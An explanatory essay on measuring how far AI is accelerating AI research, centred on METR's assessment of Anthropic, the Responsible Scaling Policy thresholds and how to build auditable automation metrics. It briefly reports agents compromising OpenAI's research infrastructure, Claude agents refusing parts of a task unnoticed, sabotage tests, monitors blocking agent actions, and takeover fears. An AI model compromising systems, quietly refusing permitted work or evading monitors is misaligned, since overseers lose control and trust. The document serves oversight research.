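Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. Epoch AI then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The pace of progress is the slope of a line through the scores of successive models, in points per year. Acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

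That ratio means little unless one point represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Suppose a new model answers ten questions that every earlier model failed. The harder those questions are than the rest, the more the model has improved. We may not be able to tell how much harder they are from the results alone, so the measured improvement depends partly on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed.

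The other measure is how much training compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. If it took 90 units last year and takes 30 this year, better methods have cut the requirement threefold. Doubling that pace would mean a ninefold cut each year, since two years of the old progress would fit into one. This measure leaves out the gains from training larger models, so it comes closer to measuring what researchers contribute. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers". But companies seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders mostly rely on the index.

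### The faster trend that began in 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve will nearly always match past data better than a straight line, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked it against the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

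Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Other upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

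Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when agents could do little of a researcher's job, so the change in pace has an obvious cause other than automation. Epoch AI could not isolate a single cause, because over the same few months companies began using more reinforcement learning and models began using more compute to answer each question.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. The benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

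A speed-up with a cause like this could fade. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of companies' compute and could no longer grow faster than the rest of that compute. The slowdown has not happened yet. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update is still equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

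### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Epoch AI used published scores, which exclude models that companies use internally but have not released. METR's assessment of Anthropic included such models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

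The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
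| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the 95% interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, so it understates the real uncertainty. Changing the assumption about how difficulty is spread gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes the newest and most important scores the least certain.

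METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also used evidence it could not publish to reach its overall judgement of "about 2", and the team was not unanimous.

### One jump or a lasting change

Anthropic had noticed a rise in its scores months earlier. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it fitted two lines to its AECI scores and tried different dates for the break between them. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. With so few models after the break, the slope of the second line depends almost entirely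 on the last one. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored no higher than expected from the old trend.

On that evidence, Mythos Preview could have been an exceptional model in an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue this, but not after adding the unreleased ones. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to METR's 1.9. METR plotted each internal model at the date it became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

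A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Under this fit, progress has still accelerated, but part of the year's gain came from a single new family of models. If this fit is right, a forecast of next year's pace should use the 1.63 figure, since the jump would not repeat.

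### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

In April, after interviewing the people responsible for the spring jump, Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It said the models available during the work were from an earlier, less capable generation. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the research was sensitive.

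By November METR had reached a different conclusion about a later period. It thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, although other factors had played a large part in late 2025. The two conclusions are compatible because a model released in spring owes most of its design to work done months earlier, when agents were weaker. AI can therefore be the main cause of the later part of an acceleration that began for other reasons.

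The 80% is METR's subjective estimate, based on several kinds of evidence. Its staff had figures for training compute and are confident that compute did not start growing faster. Compute was already growing steadily before October 2025, so that growth contributed to the earlier rate of progress but cannot explain the increase.

In the interviews, one researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, but now test many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Staff also described "signs of life" in AI doing parts of model training more autonomously. In informal Slack polls in October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how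 much of the acceleration was due to AI.

The calculations linking labour and compute are one way to check the 80%. If AI made researchers 2.5 times as fast, Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's code, Redwood Research's assumptions imply an overall pace of about 1.4 times the old one, less than half of the increase METR measured. Cotra starts from a doubled pace and calculates that AI would need to make researchers roughly ten times as fast to sustain it. Kwa's figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and models have improved since, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 by October would be very steep.

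### Other causes

The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a blogger's thread begun in 2024) responds to METR by looking at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about the same. Anthropic's did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because agents were not good enough at the time. If the leading companies had first gained from reasoning training and then gained as much again from AI help, OpenAI's slope should have doubled twice.

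This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with the 80% figure, because OpenAI's example suggests that a new training method can keep the pace high for years without further help. METR had one advantage over nostalgebraist because it saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning. It still favoured AI assistance as the explanation, but readers cannot see why it found those data persuasive.

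More compute for experiments may also have contributed to the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy them more of it. Experiment compute is separate from the compute for training the final models, which METR examined. Suppose AI doubles research labour and Anthropic doubles its experiment compute to match. With Redwood's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, labour alone would speed up research 1.46 times and compute alone 1.37 times, and together they would double its speed. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such an increase in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

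Whether Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is right depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the speedup nor the extra compute, and all of the increase is an effect of AI. But a government deciding whether to limit compute for experiments would want to know what happens if researchers keep the AI but lose the extra compute, and Tadepalli's division is more useful for that.

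The same difficulty arises whenever causes multiply each other. Suppose AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6 and everything else speeds it up by a factor of 1.25, doubling the pace from 1 to 2. Taking AI away would lower the pace from 2 to 1.25, removing 75% of the increase. Adding only AI to the old situation would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.6, producing 60% of the increase. Both percentages are correct, so a company that publishes one should say which comparison it made.

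Neither comparison can be observed, because Anthropic did not also do the past year's research without AI. Without it, the company would still have made progress, perhaps by hiring more engineers, running fewer but better-chosen experiments, or putting its money into larger training runs. The choice of starting period also affects the result. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration even if nothing else had changed.

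### What outsiders can check

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, though METR had the right to disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The compute needed to reach a fixed score measures algorithmic progress, so the public lacks this measure of pace and has only the other one.

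The missing evidence might not settle the argument. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. But with that evidence, outsiders could at least have judged whether they agreed with METR's interpretation. Anthropic's faster pace also appears in the public ECI, so outsiders can partly check the acceleration. METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted, as Cotra notes, so that figure can't be checked. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

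Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. He said that many of the conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Some of the gaps have other causes. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. Shifting compute towards capabilities could also speed up progress without any help from AI, and METR had reached no conclusion about such a shift. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

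### The factor of two

Whether the pace has doubled matters to Anthropic because of its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra's summary, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

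The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one of the company's main indicators, and got 1.97.

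The public statement was accurate if the central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it implied too much precision, because no current method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the interval around METR's own estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its review of the risk report, METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic later said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

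That is a reasonable reading of the second condition, which requires only a plausible attribution. The first is harder to judge because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI help, while METR used an average over nineteen months. Suppose AECI rose by an average of 15 points a year over those nineteen months, but by 18 points a year during the fastest sustained stretch. A current pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate.

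### From a faster pace to a rising one

Some readers found METR's results alarming because of the feedback loop between better models and faster research. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The result also exceeded the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

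According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This supports the alarmed reading, though Anthropic redacted the details. The AECI data support it less. METR fitted one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores after it, which shows that the pace rose once. If progress were compounding, the later scores would curve upwards, but one year of scores is too little to tell a gentle curve from a straight line.

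In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had thought and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. He thinks part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, and that compute for experiments may still become a bottleneck. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster pace has to accept that each unit of research effort now produces more progress than before.

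The next year of scores should help distinguish between the explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its models improve, and OpenAI's should speed up a second time, because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. If the late arrival of reasoning training is the main cause, Anthropic's scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year.

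## Assembling and auditing an honest report

METR combined several kinds of evidence to judge Anthropic's pace because none was reliable enough alone. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI had proposed 14 metrics that companies could track, also because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Five come from experiments, such as benchmark scores and tests of whether a company would catch an agent told to sabotage its research. Two come from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from facts about the organisation. Six of the 14 track how much of the research AI already does, not counting surveys about productivity.

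### Six signs of automation and their other causes

In time-tracking data, automation appears as a shift towards instructing agents and reviewing their output, but a change of priorities can have the same effect. If a team spends a month preparing a model for release, it may write less code and review more, even though agents do no more than before. The software also misses ideas people have away from their desks, and it counts an hour of exhausting review the same as an hour of routine typing.

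Headcount may fall if a few researchers with AI can do the work of many. Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and leave out staff who build products on top of existing models. But funding, the job market or a new strategy can also change headcount, and automation may raise it. As long as some steps still need people, each person becomes more valuable as AI speeds up the other steps, so a company may hire more people.

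The distribution of compute is how much goes to each stage of training, to experiments, to evaluation, to customers and to internal inference, which means running models for the company's own staff. Internal inference should grow as agents do more research, and comparing it with the compute that serves customers helps to separate automation from the company's general growth. Both measures can mislead, however. Suppose internal inference takes 10 units and customers take 40. If agents then do twice as much research, but a more efficient model needs a third of the compute for the same work, internal inference falls to 6.7 units. If internal inference instead stays at 10 units, but customers leave and their use drops to 20, the ratio of internal to customer use doubles without agents doing anything new.

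A share of compute doesn't measure effort either. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic published how it divided its compute during one week in July 2026, but warned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training leading models.

The capital share of spending can change with the price of compute. In the 100-hour example project, AI raised the share from 40% to 57%. If the price of compute then halved, the share would fall back to 40% even though the same work was automated.

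The people responsible for high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams, would record in a short survey each time whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. People may underreport AI's part because they want the credit, or because they haven't noticed its influence, as happened with the analysts in Anthropic's experiment. Reported AI involvement may also rise simply because managers start asking for an AI-written summary of every proposal.

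The last of the six metrics is a list of what agents may do without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Formal rules can differ from practice, since staff may approve agents' requests without reading them. Companies also tighten the rules for security reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down a service used for training and later restored it with more restrictions, although its agents were no less capable than before.

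Data on what agents do helps to interpret such a list. Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its live monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems.

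Chan and colleagues expect that companies can report headcount, compute and capital share fairly easily, because they already keep the records. They also point out that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened, when there may be less time to respond.

### Producing the figure

A company can combine these metrics with a task list to produce a figure that outsiders can check. The order of the steps matters, because it stops anyone from choosing the method after seeing the result:

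1. Fix the question and the unit. For example: "What share of the hours our researchers worked in 2024 went to tasks that AI now leads?" The same document should define AI R&D and "leads".
2. Freeze the task list and the weights before anyone rates a task.
3. State the baseline for every claim that AI improved something, along with equal budgets for both sides, the cost of building the tool, and whether outsiders have reproduced the result.
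4. Have at least two people who know the work, and models from at least two developers, rate the same random sample without seeing each other's answers. Publish how often they agree.
5. Attach evidence to each rating, such as logs, a test result or the finished work. A record of an agent running is not enough. The investment site Webull describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.
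6. Recalculate the figure with other reasonable weights, and with the strictest and most lenient ratings, then report the range.
7. Log every task that is new, gone or split, and rate the same year on both versions of the list.
8. Invite an outside audit, and let the auditor choose which ratings to recheck.
9. Publish corrections, keeping the old figure next to the new one with the reason for the change.

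The audit should also cover what the company left out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether excluding that evidence was appropriate.

Raw agreement between raters can look better than it is. Suppose two raters each put 26% of tasks at AL4 or above, and for 80% of tasks they agree on whether AI has reached that level. If they had assigned the same number of ratings at random, they would still have agreed on 61.5% of tasks (0.26² + 0.74²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, allows for this:

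kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.615) ÷ (1 − 0.615), or about 0.48, so the raters got slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The company should report agreement between people and models separately from agreement between models, because models may miss the same things.

### A filled-in report

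Suppose an AI company wants to know what share of its R&D was led by AI in October 2026. It uses Epoch AI's six categories and weights each by the hours its researchers spent on it in 2024. "Human time left" is how long people now spend on work that took 100 hours in 2024. Confidence depends on how much evidence the raters had and how closely they agreed.

| Category | Weight | Automation level | Test evidence | Observed use | Human time left | Confidence |
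|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 5% | Mostly AL2, none at AL4 | None | AI drafted options for 9 of 12 major decisions | 5 hours | Low |
| Design | 15% | Mostly AL3, 20% at AL4 | Beat the typical expert on 4 of 8 design tasks | Agents proposed 30% of experiments | 12 hours | Low |
| Build | 40% | Mostly AL4 (60%) | Completed 84 of 100 past coding jobs | Agents wrote 88% of merged code | 10 hours | Medium |
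| Run | 15% | Mostly AL3, 40% at AL4 | Diagnosed 31 of 50 past failures | Agents monitored 70% of training runs | 6 hours | High |
| Analyse | 15% | Mostly AL3, 20% at AL4 | Found 11 of 20 planted errors | Agents drafted half of the analyses | 12 hours | Medium |
| Communicate | 10% | Mostly AL3, 20% at AL4 | None | Agents drafted 65% of weekly summaries | 7 hours | Low |

No task is at AL5. To get the headline figure, the company multiplies each weight by the share of that category at AL4 and adds up the results:

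(5 × 0) + (15 × 0.2) + (40 × 0.6) + (15 × 0.4) + (15 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.2) = 38%

The company also asks its research managers how much each category contributes to the success of a project. They give deciding 25%, designing 20%, building 20%, running 10%, analysing 20% and communicating 5%. With the same ratings, the headline becomes:

(25 × 0) + (20 × 0.2) + (20 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.4) + (20 × 0.2) + (5 × 0.2) = 25%

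Most of the difference comes from coding. It took 40% of researchers' time in 2024, but managers think it contributes only 20% of the value.

The raters also disagreed about coding. The strictest put 45% of it at AL4 and the most lenient put 70% there, so the AI-led share ranges from 32% to 42% by hours and from 22% to 27% by value. Disagreement about the other categories would widen both ranges. The company could publish the result in one sentence: "AI led 38% of our R&D by 2024 hours (range 32% to 42%) and 25% by managers' estimates of value (range 22% to 27%), and it did no task autonomously."

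The remaining human time totals 52 hours, so uplift on old tasks is 100 ÷ 52, or 1.92. The two headline figures don't show this gain, which comes partly from tasks that AI speeds up but doesn't lead.

### Making the figure look bigger or smaller

The 88% in the same table is the share of merged code. The company's press office could announce that "AI now does 88% of our work", which would be misleading only because it changed the unit. With Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55 and no extra compute, the uplift of 1.92 would make R&D only about 1.4 times as fast, but the press office could round the 1.92 and say that research now moves twice as fast.

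Other people can exaggerate a company's figures even when the company doesn't. The State of AI criticised a viral post for treating an Anthropic report as a story about how quickly people adopt AI, when it was mostly an argument about governance. The report also acknowledged that Claude still fell well short of people at choosing goals.

A company may want a smaller figure if a larger one would trigger its safety rules. Suppose the imaginary company has promised stronger safeguards once AI leads 40% of its R&D. At 38%, it is just under the limit, but the lenient ratings put it over. It could look safer by publishing only the 25% figure. Weighting tasks by the hours people work on them now would give at most 28%, because automated tasks take up little human time. The company could also make staff click "approve" on each design choice in a quarter of the AI-led coding and re-rate that work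 as AL3, which would lower the 38% to 32% even if nobody read what they were approving.

Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the results. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing it. An estimate just below a limit, like Anthropic's 1.97, does not prove that the company manipulated it.

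One remedy is to define the safety threshold using the frozen task list and weights, and compare it with the upper end of the range. At 42%, the imaginary company would have to strengthen its safeguards. It should also use the same figure in its advertising, investor documents and safety reports. If it told investors 88% and regulators 25%, anyone who read both could ask it to explain the difference.

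### What companies keep secret

Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys and most benchmark results as low in sensitivity. They rate compute use and AI's part in major decisions as highly sensitive because competitors could use this information to learn about a company's resources and strategy. Many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute for their main training runs in 2024. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors.

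Companies sometimes publish data they had kept secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He suggested that companies agree on limits on this loss, and that each stop at a limit until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In December Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that labs rarely share such data. Loss measures how much models have improved, whether people or AI did the research, so a report could include it alongside an automation share but not in place of one.

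For information that companies won't publish, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Compute use, capital share, AI's part in major decisions and incidents of agents subverting research would suit this approach. The public would see the trend without learning any one company's resources, though a total could hide one company automating much faster than the rest.

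### Outside evaluators

Another option is to let evaluators see confidential records and publish their conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as its automation index. The next month it began giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential details, as it did with most of METR's best evidence about acceleration. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

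Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These ties are a reason to have several evaluators, but they did not stop METR from judging in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR has access only as long as Anthropic consents.

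In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to rely on audits of whether AI could escape human control. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, so she wants companies to publish the evidence itself. Estimates of the share of AI R&D that is automated have a similar problem. An auditor can check the logs and the arithmetic, but there is no accepted rule for how to weigh an hour of choosing projects against an hour of coding. If the ratings and weights are public, readers who disagree with them can at least recalculate the result.

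Even an accurate estimate of the share of AI research and development that is automated would not show whether staff can still follow the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* therefore proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for the work, who would answer without AI help, and stop the work if those people don't understand it.

### What the law requires

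No law in force appears to require AI companies to publish what share of their research and development is automated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, Chan and colleagues report. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. Neither disclosure measures how much research AI does. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to Chan and Huamani.

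OpenAI said in September 2026 that companies should be legally required to track publicly their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and that it would keep reporting "even without such a requirement". Until there is a requirement, each company can choose its own metrics and stop publishing them whenever it likes. A law would need to specify the unit, the weights and the level of automation that counts, because the imaginary company could answer 88%, 38%, 25% or 0% if it were asked only for "the percentage of R&D done by AI".
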